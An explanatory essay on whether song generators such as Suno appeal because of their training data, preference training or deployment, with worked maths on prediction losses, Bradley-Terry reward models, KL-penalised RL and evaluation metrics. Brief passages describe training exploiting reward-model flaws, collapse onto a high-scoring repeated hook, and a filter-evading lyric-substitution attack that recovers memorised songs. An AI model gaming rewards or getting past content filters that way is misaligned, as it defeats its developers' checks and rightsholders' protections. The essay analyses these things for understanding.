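# Whether generative models optimise for user engagement or match their training data

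## How generative models learn from recordings and from people's choices

A generative model is a computer program that produces new songs, images or text after training on a large collection of existing ones. Some of this output holds people's attention, possibly because the models reproduce the qualities of their training data, much of which people already liked. Other possible reasons are that developers trained the models further on people's reactions, or that something in the product or its users adds the appeal later. Music is a good case for examining these explanations because song generators learn from recordings that listeners chose to keep, and the companies that run them increasingly collect users' choices between generated songs.

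In Future of Being Human's *AI turned my class into a song*, an instructor at Arizona State University describes a song that a student made about the class with ChatGPT and Suno, a commercial song generator, and reports being unable to stop listening to it. A writer for Scientific American generated a song with Suno and doubted that it was distinguishable from a human-made one, but felt no wish to replay it. The writer added that most songs don't prompt that wish either. In the opinion piece *Spotify needs to start labeling AI-generated music before it’s too late*, Frantz (2026) reports that Sienna Rose, a singer Frantz describes as wholly AI-generated, has more than 4 million monthly Spotify listeners. A monthly count shows how many people played an artist, but gives little idea of how many returned to play another song.

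Three explanations could cover the class song:

- The data explanation: the song appeals because the model learned from recordings that were already appealing.
- The training explanation: the song appeals because further training moved the model toward what people choose or attend to.
- The deployment explanation: the appeal enters after training, through system prompts (standing instructions that a developer adds to each user's request), product design and users' own selection.

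All of these explanations can be true of the same song. The instructor was listening to a song about their own class, made by one of their students, so some of its appeal may not come from the model. The student may also have discarded several duller versions. To tell the explanations apart, we need to know what each stage of training does to a model.

### Training by prediction

A base model is a generative model that has learned only to predict or reconstruct existing content and has not yet been trained on people's judgments of its output. A digital recording holds tens of thousands of numbers for every second of sound, which makes it awkward to predict directly, so most systems compress it first. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) gives the figures for MusicGen, an open model that turns text descriptions into music. MusicGen's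 compressor cuts a recording into 50 frames a second and describes each frame with four tokens, each an entry from a table of 2,048. A second of music becomes 200 tokens, and a 30-second clip becomes 6,000.

During training the model receives a text description and the tokens so far, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really did come next, added up over the recording:

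loss = − Σ log p(token | earlier tokens, description)

If the model gave the real next token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. If the model gave it 1%, it adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, over a great many recordings, so that the total falls. To make a new song the model then draws one token after another from its own predictions, and a decoder turns the tokens back into sound. (MusicGen staggers its four streams of tokens so as to predict them in parallel, which saves steps and leaves the principle alone.)

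For diffusion models, developers instead mix a known amount of random noise into a compressed recording and train the network to estimate that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the noise added. To generate audio, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the text description. Flow matching is a similar method in which the network learns the direction from noise to a recording. Suno uses next-token prediction. According to Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a podcast interview with the company's chief executive, it chose this method to favour full songs over crisp clips.

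None of these losses has a term for whether anyone enjoys the result. If a song that millions love and a song that nobody finishes each appear once in the data, an equal improvement in predicting either one lowers the loss by the same amount. Training by prediction moves the model toward the training distribution, meaning the relative frequencies of different kinds of content in the data, as weighted in training.

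A model that has learned to predict a collection of well-loved songs will tend to produce songs that share their features, including catchy choruses as well as drum sounds. However, the loss has no term for appeal, so it does not distinguish appealing features from merely common ones. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025), which argues for wider use of preference methods, goes further and concludes that prediction captures surface patterns and misses the deeper qualities that make music pleasing. The form of the loss does not support that stronger conclusion.

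People's judgments can also influence a model before anyone compares two generated songs. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe developers who filter their training recordings with models that predict human ratings of quality, and others who label each clip with its quality so that they can request high-quality output when generating. The way a developer samples from a model also affects its output. Many diffusion systems use classifier-free guidance, which computes one prediction with the text description and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. This makes the output follow the description more closely and vary less. A model's output can therefore depart from its training distribution even if the model was never trained on people's choices.

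### Training on people's choices

Preference training is further training that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that people chose, or that a model predicts they would choose. The model produces two outputs for the same prompt, such as two versions of an upbeat workout track, and a person picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write taste down as a formula, and because, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good answer themselves. Lambert adds that the pairs work best when they come from the model in training or a closely related one, since models differ in the outputs they tend to produce.

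From a large pile of such choices, developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. Write s(A) for the score of output A. Then

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the reward model scores one workout track 3.2 and another 2.2. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that the higher-scoring track will win 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 73% of comparisons. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Fitting uses the same kind of loss as before, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. At a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the higher-scoring track wins, and the adjustment widens the gap. If the lower-scoring track wins, the loss is 1.31, and a larger adjustment narrows the gap. When 73 in 100 listeners pick the higher-scoring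 track, these adjustments balance at a gap of almost exactly 1.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. A score therefore doesn't show whether a track is good in any absolute sense. Neither does the data behind it because, as Lambert stresses, the chosen output was only preferred to the alternative shown, and both may be poor. The formula also hides disagreement. If half of all listeners love the first track and hate the second, and the other half feel the reverse, the best-fitting gap is zero, just as it would be if nobody could tell the tracks apart. This is a real loss of information for music, because tastes differ so much.

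With the reward model in hand, developers return to the generator. It produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Left alone, this process can find outputs that exploit flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the reference model, which is the model from which preference training starts:

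objective = average score − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

KL divergence, the second quantity, measures in nats how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the penalty for each nat. MusicRL, an early music system, used this method with about 300,000 pairwise choices gathered by its developers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator directly on recorded choices, without a separate reward model. This is possible because there is a known algebraic link between any reward and the model that best satisfies the penalised objective. The loss falls when the generator, compared with the reference model, raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. Diffusion models have no convenient formula for those probabilities, so developers instead compare how well the model removes noise from each of the two clips.

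### Stated preference and engagement

The procedure works with any signal that ranks outputs, and the signal decides what the score comes to stand for. A stated preference is an explicit judgment. The common forms are:

- picking the better of two or more outputs;
- marking how much better one is, for instance on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better";
- scoring a single output, often from 1 to 5;
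- pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a response.

Engagement is measured behaviour toward content:

- clicks and likes;
- listening time;
- skips and replays;
- return visits.

The distinction between engagement and stated preference is partly a matter of convention. A like on a published song counts as engagement and a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer counts as stated preference, though the user does nearly the same thing in both cases. The distinction is even less clear for image generators. Lambert describes how Midjourney shows users several images for each prompt and how companies of this kind train on which one the user selected. These users are choosing between outputs, but they do it while working on their own projects, not as hired judges. Collecting these choices also does not prove that a company trains on them. Lambert notes that some applications use them only to compare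 models.

Engagement with a product can also differ from engagement with what it generates. Shulman says in the Sequoia Capital interview that on any given day 90% of Suno's users make something, and that making it is the entertaining part. So an hour spent in the app may reflect enjoyment of writing prompts more than interest in the finished songs.

The nearest thing to a first-hand account of how a large commercial music service learns from its users comes from a founder of Suno, speaking on a venture capital firm's podcast. He says Suno collects preference data from users, uses it to judge which research ideas work, and feeds it back into the models through reinforcement learning. He also says that when users prefer a new model by 10 or 15% in tests, their use of it and the product's growth may not rise to match. He gives no data that would let readers check these claims, but he could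 have told a simpler story in which the models users prefer also get used more. "Preference data" could mean choices between clips, plays and skips, or both.

### Measuring closeness to human-made work

If a model's output appeals because the training data did, it should resemble that data, and preference training that adds something of its own should leave a measurable shift. KL divergence captures the shift between two models. For distributions P and Q,

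KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Suppose a reference model produces ballads and dance tracks equally often, and preference training moves it to 90% dance tracks. Counting only this difference, the divergence of the new model from the old is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Identical models have a divergence of zero. The order matters, because the divergence of the old model from the new is about 0.51 nats.

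KL divergence cannot directly compare a model with human music, because nobody can write down the probability that human musicians would produce a given recording. A low value shows that a model has stayed near its reference model, whether or not that model resembled human music. For comparisons with human work, researchers use distributional distances, which need only a set of generated clips and a set of human-made ones.

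The standard one for music is Fréchet audio distance. An audio encoder, a separate network that turns a clip into a list of numbers summarising how it sounds, processes every clip in both sets. The researcher then fits a bell curve to each set of lists and measures how far apart the curves lie:

FAD = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^(1/2))

Here μ is the mean and Σ the covariance (how widely the numbers spread and how they vary together), with g for the generated clips and r for the reference clips. If the encoder produced a single number per clip, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Two sets with the same mean and covariance get a distance of zero even if their distributions have different shapes. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that estimates from few clips tend to be too high,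 so a system can look worse just because it was tested on fewer clips.

MAUVE-type divergences sort the encoded clips into clusters, count how many generated and how many human-made clips fall into each, and compare the two sets of counts. This method doesn't assume that the encoded clips follow a bell curve, and it can detect a missing style that an average would hide.

Both kinds of distance miss errors that their encoder barely registers, so a model that plays wrong notes can still score well. Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* by deliberately damaging music. In one experiment they shifted the pitch and timing of more and more notes in digital scores, rendered the results as clean audio, and checked whether the distances ranked the sets from least to most damaged. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is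 no relation, features from VGGish, the encoder originally used for Fréchet audio distance, scored 0.53, averaged over two of the better-performing measures. Features from a medium-sized MusicGen scored 0.98.

The same researchers then had crowdworkers compare 2,520 pairs of instrumental clips from seven open systems without seeing the prompts. They used these choices to give each system a Bradley-Terry score and ranked the systems by score. The rank correlation with listeners' choices was 0.14 for standard Fréchet audio distance and 0.62 for the researchers' own MAUVE-type measure, which uses an encoder trained on music. The researchers call the second result statistically significant, but its p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is based on only seven systems. Their measure also ranked Stable Audio Open first, while listeners ranked it fifth.

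The reference set matters at least as much for the question of appeal. Huang and colleagues recommend as their default a collection of 4,230 pop clips that favours songs with high play counts. This is sensible, because an older, common choice contains recordings that their own captions describe as low-quality. But a model scores well against the popular set when its output is close to music that people already played a lot. If preference training moved a model's output away from its training distribution and toward hits, the measured distance from the popular set could fall, and the model would look more faithful to human music even though it matched its own training data less closely. Using the training data as the reference set would avoid this problem, but outsiders seldom can, because most developers do not disclose it.

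### Three meanings of "optimise for engagement"

Someone who claims that a song generator "optimises for engagement" may be talking about the developer's aim. A company that sells subscriptions presumably wants its users to come back, but it can still train its model only on prediction.

The claim may instead be about the quantity that training increased. If a reward model learned to predict listening time, and the update raised the score it gave, then training optimised for predicted listening time, whatever the developer intended. A developer who cares only about quality might still end up with a model that puts its hooks early, if it collects choices between short clips and people pick whichever one catches their attention in the first few seconds.

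The claim may instead be that the model itself pursues engagement as a goal, meaning that it works out what will hold a listener's attention and selects its output for that reason. This claim is much stronger, and a model can produce very engaging songs even if it is false. Suppose that listeners tended to pick songs with early choruses and that training made early choruses more common. The model might keep producing them for an audience that hated them, whereas a model with engagement as its goal would stop once it had evidence of the new audience's tastes.

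Most of the available evidence concerns what training increased, because technical papers report which signal the developers collected, which objective they used, and how the scores changed. Evidence about companies' aims comes from what they tell the public and their investors. To show that a model itself has a goal, researchers would have to vary its circumstances and see whether it adapts, or examine its internal workings. High listener ratings don't show that it has one. Shulman's account of Suno supports the claim that training increased some measure of what users prefer. It doesn't establish whether that measure includes replays or listening time, and it is not evidence that the model has any goal regarding its listeners.

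## The case that the appeal comes from the training data

A recording has usually passed several rounds of selection before it reaches a training corpus. The songwriter drops weak ideas, the band keeps its best take, a label turns down most of what it hears, and listeners and archives decide which songs stay in circulation. If the data explanation is right, a model that accurately imitates the remaining recordings will make songs that are appealing for the same reasons, without separate training on what listeners like.

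This explanation is stronger than it may look, because even an obscure release is a finished piece of music. Someone tuned the instruments, found a singer who could hold the melody and threw away the bad takes. A model that only matched the average release would still make better recordings than most people could make at home, and that may be much of what impresses someone who hears a generated song about their own class. The explanation also fits a study of music datasets by Modrzejewski and colleagues, which reports that only a small fraction of the recorded hours come from non-Western genres and that models perform unevenly across genres as a result. But performance isn't the same as appeal, and people's choices between generated songs could be just as skewed toward Western music.

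### How selective the known corpora are

The argument holds only if people actually selected what is in the training corpora. Among commercial models, Suno's has the most public evidence about its corpus, because record labels sued the company. In its first court answer, in August 2024, Suno said its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable ..." on the open internet, amounting to tens of millions of recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. On 1 September 2026 Suno admitted that it had obtained training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a downloading tool, as the same outlet reports in *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). It repeated the admission on 20 October in its answer to a second suit, while maintaining that this was fair use. These statements concern the models before v6, and Suno says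 it trained v6 on different data.

"Essentially all" files of "reasonable quality" describes a very broad collection with a minimum standard. Artists selected nearly everything in it, but anyone can upload to YouTube, so the corpus presumably includes many songs that almost nobody has played. It certainly includes hits too. Experts for Universal and Sony compared audio fingerprints of Suno's files with the labels' catalogues, and the resulting list of 60,202 recordings includes "Gangnam Style", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *BTS, Psy songs among 60,000 allegedly used by Suno to train AI*. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI* reports that the labels called a similar list, of 61,026 recordings, "only a small fraction" of their matches. We don't know what share of the corpus was famous songs.

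Outsiders know less about most other systems. Of the 105 entries in the comparison tables that Modrzejewski and colleagues compiled, 43 have training data that is undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. Qwen-Music's developers say they used more than five million hours of music but don't name the sources. MusicGen's developers do name their sources, which supplied about 20,000 hours of licensed music. The larger Stable Audio 3 models were trained on music from AudioSparx, a commercial music library, and on openly licensed recordings. A library like that may favour music that works well behind a video, which is a different kind of appeal from making people want to hear a song again.

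Filtering recordings by predicted human ratings may favour popular styles even without play counts. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe research in which scorers trained on SongEval, a set of rated songs, learned to use genre as a proxy for quality and rated pop too highly. A developer who used such a scorer to remove low-scoring recordings would raise the share of pop in the corpus. They also cite a finding that aesthetic features predict which songs become popular on generative platforms. Selecting for high aesthetic scores may therefore partly select for popularity, at least with those platforms' audiences.

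### Counting recordings and counting plays

A developer also has to decide how much each recording counts, and this can matter as much as which recordings are in the corpus. Suppose that a corpus has 100 songs, of which 10 are catchy. Listeners play songs from it 1,000 times, and 600 of those plays go to the catchy ones. Training minimises

total loss = Σ weight(song) × loss(song)

If each recording counts once, every weight is 1 and catchy songs make up 10% of what the model learns to imitate, so a perfect imitator will produce 10% catchy songs. If each play counts once, a catchy song has a weight of 60 and any other song a weight of about 4.4, so a perfect imitator will produce 60% catchy songs. The recordings and the training method are the same in both cases, and nobody has given feedback on the model's output.

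The loss really does hold the model to these shares. Ignore everything about a song except whether it is catchy, and let q be the share of catchy songs that the model produces. When each recording counts once, the average loss is

−0.1 log q − 0.9 log(1 − q)

Suppose 10% of the songs in a training set are catchy, and a model produces a catchy song with probability q. Its average loss is −0.1 ln q − 0.9 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.1, where it is 0.33. A model that produced 60% catchy songs would have a loss of 0.88, so further training would make its output less catchy. If songs are instead counted once per play, and catchy songs get 60% of plays, the weights 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.6 and 0.4. The loss is then 0.67 for the model that produces 60% catchy songs and 1.42 for the one that produces 10%.

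Someone who found most of the second model's songs catchy might well conclude that its developer had trained it on listeners' reactions. In a sense this would be right, since play counts are listeners' reactions and weighting by them is mathematically close to adding a reward, but those listeners were reacting to human recordings rather than to the model's songs.

Weighting can also happen by accident. Hits tend to be online in several versions, such as re-uploads, live recordings and compilations. If each catchy song in the example had five copies and every other song had one, a developer who counted each file once would train on 50 catchy files out of 140, or 36%. Removing exact duplicates would lower that share, but live versions and covers would probably remain. A corpus built by downloading everything may therefore overrepresent well-loved songs. How far this applied to Suno depends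 on how it removed duplicates, which is still unclear from the public record of the lawsuits.

### How sampling can polish the output

Even a model that matched its corpus exactly might not sound like an average draw from it, because developers rarely sample from a model's predictions without adjusting them. One adjustment is temperature, a number T that changes how often unlikely tokens come up:

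new probability of a token = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

A sampling temperature (T) of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for three possible next tokens become 78%, 20% and 2%.

Lowering the sampling temperature can make the output much more polished. Suppose that at every step the model assigns 99% probability to a token that fits the music and 1% to one that doesn't. A 30-second MusicGen clip has 6,000 tokens, so it would contain about 60 misfits. At T = 0.5, the chance of a misfit falls to about 0.01%, and the average clip has less than one. Real predictions are messier, but the example shows how the same model can produce much cleaner output without further training.

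However, a low temperature favours common outputs, which may not be the ones people like. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a catchy chorus and a 90% chance of writing an ordinary one. If we treat this as a single choice, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a catchy chorus to about 1%. If a model trained on data weighted by plays has a 60% chance of writing a catchy chorus, the same change raises that chance to about 69%. Low temperature therefore supports the data explanation most when the training data already leans toward appealing songs.

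Temperature also changes every kind of variety together, although Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) point out in *MusicRL* that variety is welcome in melody and performance but not in musicality or in how well a song fits its prompt. They chose T = 0.99 by ear as a good trade-off between quality and diversity. That would raise the 60% token above only to 60.2%, so the appeal of their base model owed very little to this setting. Choosing the temperature by ear is a small amount of human feedback on output, but it didn't change the model's weights.

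Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference that the text description makes, can go further. At each denoising step the sampler computes

guided prediction = P₀ + w × (P₁ − P₀)

where P₀ is the prediction without the description, P₁ is the prediction with it, and w is usually above 1. Roughly speaking, this multiplies how common each kind of recording is overall by a factor of (share with the description / share overall)^w.

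Suppose 20% of all recordings in a corpus have a professional mix, but 40% of those described as "radio-ready pop" do. Given that description, a model that matched the corpus would produce a professional mix 40% of the time. Guidance with w = 3 raises the figure to about 83%, more than double the rate in the matching recordings. If captions contain words associated with popular songs, guidance will exaggerate the features of those songs in the same way. Both kinds of adjustment may matter for Suno, whose v3.5 and v4 systems combined a next-token transformer with a diffusion model, according to Munich Regional Court I (2026).

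### Memorised songs

Appeal comes most directly from the training data when a model reproduces a song it learned from. If the output has the tune of "Forever Young", people might like it for the same reasons they like the original.

The Munich court dealt with outputs of this kind in a case that GEMA, the German music collecting society, brought against Suno over six compositions. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They used 338 prompts, from 4 for the chorus of "Mambo No. 5" to 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit. On 31 July 2026 the court ruled largely for GEMA, though Suno can appeal. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court compared the outputs with the training songs, concluded that Suno's v3.5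 and v4 models had memorised the works, and held that an output need not be identical to the original. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reports that the court also held that the model and its memorised data, rather than the prompts, had determined the substance of the outputs.

Suno argued that complete lyrics fix the number of syllables and the stresses, and so dictate the rhythm and the outline of the melody. This seems right about rhythm but much less convincing about pitch, since one can set the same words to many tunes. Suno also argued that its model's parameters were too small to store even 1% of the training data, and asked why these six songs would be among what was stored. But 1% of tens of millions of recordings is still hundreds of thousands of songs, and these could plausibly include hits. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), a paper on how song generators represent artists, notes that generative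 models are more likely to replicate items that are duplicated in their training data. All six songs were well known, and well-known songs probably have the most copies online.

The ruling is weak evidence of how often this happens. GEMA said it had picked the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly, and its prompts contained the songs' own words. The court rejected one of GEMA's claims because a song that takes up to 176 attempts to retrieve is not available whenever a user wants it. It also wrote that not all models memorise their training data.

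Research on other systems likewise suggests that copying depends heavily on what the user supplies. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) audited a generator of stems, the separate instrument tracks of a mix. The researchers took one case in which it had reproduced a training stem and reran it with eight different random seeds. The model reproduced the stem all eight times when given the original accompanying audio, and never without it. Across the audit, they found few reproductions of training stems that the system's record of inputs did not already account for. Lyrics can act as a similarly specific cue. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite an attack that replaced lyrics with similar-sounding words, which got past the filters of commercial and open generators and still produced memorised songs.

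Low reported rates of copying may be underestimates, because the usual tests can miss copies. In the audit, listeners judged every stem that a detector flagged, and each detector was scored on the confirmed copies. A token-matching test of the kind used for MusicGen flagged four stems, all unrelated to the training data. Another, modelled on a test from MusicLM, found one confirmed copy and flagged 33 unrelated stems. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), on a system that writes full songs as notes, warns that a model that merely replicates training examples can still look perfect on quality metrics. The paper instead checks whether a generated melody is extremely close to one training melody and clearly further from the second-closest. A song that merely follows a common style should be about equally close to several.

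The data explanation is hard to dispute when an output reproduces a known tune, because the tune must have come from the recordings. Preference training could make such outputs more frequent if people tend to pick the clip that sounds familiar. But the student's song about a class presumably had new words, and nothing suggests that it copied a particular song. For songs like that, the data explanation has to rest on general features of the corpus.

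### Why imitation may not be enough

A model can match a corpus on average without matching its most loved works. When each recording counts once, nine out of ten songs from the perfect imitator in the example are not catchy. The Scientific American writer had roughly this experience with a generated song. The data explanation accounts well for competent, pleasant songs, but less well for songs that people can't stop playing, unless these are lucky draws or the corpus leans toward hits.

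Real models also imitate imperfectly, and the loss doesn't weight errors by how much listeners mind them. If the best moment of a 30-second clip depends on 60 of its 6,000 tokens, those tokens make up only 1% of the terms summed in the loss. A model could predict drums and background texture very well, have a low total loss, and still generate forgettable choruses.

Cideron and colleagues make a related objection, that next-token prediction "lacks any prior knowledge about musicality" that could bias a model toward appealing music. This was part of their case for preference training, and listeners preferred the versions of their model that had it. They are right about the prediction task, but a trained model also depends on its corpus, which can supply the bias that the task lacks. Developers could weight recordings by plays, or keep only those that raters score highly. A rightsholder can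 also make the selection, as Warner did when it decided which of its music to provide for Suno's v6. The room for improvement in one base model doesn't show how good a base model with better-chosen data would have been.

I think this reply succeeds as a matter of principle, but weighting has costs. Play counts partly measure marketing, playlist placement and the fame of the singer, none of which a model can reproduce in sound. Heavy weighting also shrinks the corpus in effect. A standard measure of the effective size of a weighted sample is

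(Σ weight)² / Σ weight²

For the play-weighted corpus above, this gives about 26 songs instead of 100. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite evidence that audio diffusion models memorise more as their training sets shrink, so a developer who weights the hits too heavily may get a model that copies them. Methods to counter this include the one in *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025), which steers a model away from memorised content during generation.

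Weighting the training recordings also cannot target some faults. If a generator slurs its consonants in a way that no human singer does, none of the recordings has this fault, so giving some of them more weight than others would not target it. More data or a larger model might eventually remove it. The developer would have to play listeners the model's own songs to learn how much they mind the slurring compared with a dull chorus or a thin drum sound.

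## The case that preference training changes what the model produces

Preference training uses listeners' judgments of the model's own songs to change the model. The best support for the training explanation is a short algebraic derivation of the exact distribution that a perfectly successful training run would produce.

### The target of preference training

The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Write p₀(x) for the probability that the reference model gives to a clip x, p(x) for the probability under the model in training, and r(x) for the clip's reward. Then

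J = Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / p₀(x))

Since r(x) equals β ln exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J = −β Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / [p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)] )

The values in square brackets don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting this back gives

J = β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

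Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is largest when p equals p*. The best possible model therefore gives each clip a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, derives the result this way. Solving the same formula for the reward gives the link between rewards and models that DPO relies on.

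Suppose a reference model produces three kinds of clip: plain ones with a reward of 0, pleasant ones with a reward of 1 and catchy ones with a reward of 2.

| | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (reward 0) | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Pleasant (reward 1) | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Catchy (reward 2) | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.94 |
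| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.30 | 2.0 |

At β = 1, a model that produced only catchy clips would have an average reward of 2 but a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, so it would score −0.3. The unchanged reference model would score 0.5, and the optimum scores 0.77.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, rewrite the formula as a comparison between two outputs:

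ln(p*(A) / p*(B)) = ln(p₀(A) / p₀(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

This shows when a rare output overtakes a common one. Catchy clips overtake plain ones when β falls below 2/ln 6, or about 1.12, and overtake pleasant ones below 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, even a 0.1 difference in reward makes one of two initially equally likely outputs more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so interpreting a value of β requires knowing the scale of the rewards.

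### Why real training only approximates the target

The network may be unable to represent the target exactly, since the formula adjusts every possible clip separately while a network adjusts them all through shared internal numbers. The model also learns from its own samples. If a run draws 300,000 clips, a kind of clip that turns up once in ten million will probably never appear, so the reward model won't score it, however high its reward would be. Training might still make it more common by rewarding other clips that share some of its features.

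Developers also tend to stop training well before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on the safety of models trained by prediction, observes that adding an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the run at a chosen KL divergence. In that case, the stopping point determines how far the model moves, and β may have little effect.

All the same, the formula gives a useful picture of partial training. If rewards under the reference model follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the optimum at each value of β raises the average reward by

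gain = σ × √(2 × KL)

So doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. An earlier experiment with chatbots found roughly this square-root pattern throughout training. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites this result as something its account had yet to explain. The pattern would make sense if rewards followed a bell curve, although they need not.

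### Conditioning or optimisation

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The probability of a clip, given that a listener liked it, is proportional to the clip's original probability times the chance that the listener would like it. If that chance is proportional to exp(reward/β), Bayes' rule gives the training target. On this conditioning reading, preference training updates the reference model on the information that its output is liked.

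Suppose a listener hears clips from the reference model and likes every catchy one, 37% of the pleasant ones and 14% of the plain ones. If we keep only the clips the listener likes, about 29% survive, in the same proportions as the optimum at β = 1. Lowering β to 0.25 is like keeping only the clips that four such listeners, judging independently, all like. About 11% survive, and 95% of those are catchy. The model needs no new abilities in either case, because the reference model made every surviving clip.

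Korbak and colleagues support this reading by pointing out that, without the penalty, the best model would produce only the highest-scoring output, over and over, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Other methods that move a model toward a target distribution without maximising a reward get results comparable to penalised training. Korbak and colleagues conclude that preference training succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that maximising reward is a poor description of it. This is a good argument about why the penalty matters, but the target distribution still includes the reward, and a low β gives the reward most of the influence.

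The conditioning reading also depends on what it means to say that the reference model "could already do" something. A network like MusicGen gives at least a tiny probability to nearly every combination of tokens, so in this sense it could already produce almost any clip, including pure noise. The claim that training only reweights existing possibilities is then almost always true but rules out very little.

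The example can be extended with a fourth kind of clip, a four-second hook that repeats without a break. One in every million clips from the reference model is of this kind, and the reward model scores it 6. The repeated hook makes up 0.02% of the optimum at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.25. Mathematically this is still conditioning, but it would be strange to say that the result reproduces the training data. This case better suits the optimisation reading, in which training has searched the model's rare outputs for whatever scores highest.

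Both readings describe the same formula, so it makes more sense to ask how far a given model has moved from its reference model. Conditioning the reference model on an event of probability p gives a divergence of ln(1/p) nats. A divergence of 0.3 nats is therefore like selecting the best 74% of outputs, while 13.8 nats is like selecting one in a million. An average shift of just 0.001 nats per token adds up to 6 nats over the 6,000 tokens of a MusicGen clip, which is enough to make a kind of clip that used to appear once in 400 attempts appear nearly every time. However, this measures change only from the reference model, which a developer may already have trained on selected examples.

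### Evidence from mathematics

Researchers have tested whether reinforcement learning adds new behaviour or only makes existing behaviour more common. They have done this mostly in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more common, the trained model should have a higher pass@1, but the base model should catch up when both get many attempts.

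Several results fit that pattern. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises an influential earlier study in which reinforcement learning often raised pass@1 but left the range of solvable problems unchanged or narrowed it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29. The researchers attribute most of the gain from short training runs to better formatting, and say longer training can add a modest improvement in reasoning.

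Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices responsible for the gain from reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from the AIME, a hard school competition, the training raised a base model's accuracy per attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then generated answers using both models, taking the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed and sampling from the base model everywhere else. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, about 90% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

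The base model wrote 96% of each successful solution, so it must already have had most of the skill. But accuracy reached only 14.7% when the researchers kept the "Alright" opening and used the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement. Power sampling, which raises the base model's probabilities to the fourth power and so makes its likely outputs even likelier, brought no consistent gain on the AIME problems. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) similarly found limited gains from exaggerating a model's existing probabilities and larger ones from rewarding correct answers.

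These experiments separate two claims that are often both called "sharpening". The first is that reinforcement learning makes a model produce its most likely outputs even more often, and the evidence counts against this as a full explanation. The second is that it makes the model favour good solutions it would otherwise reach only occasionally, which much of the evidence supports. For songs, the equivalent would be a model that makes a few different choices, perhaps about when the chorus arrives, and otherwise writes as the base model would. The 4% figure may not apply to music.

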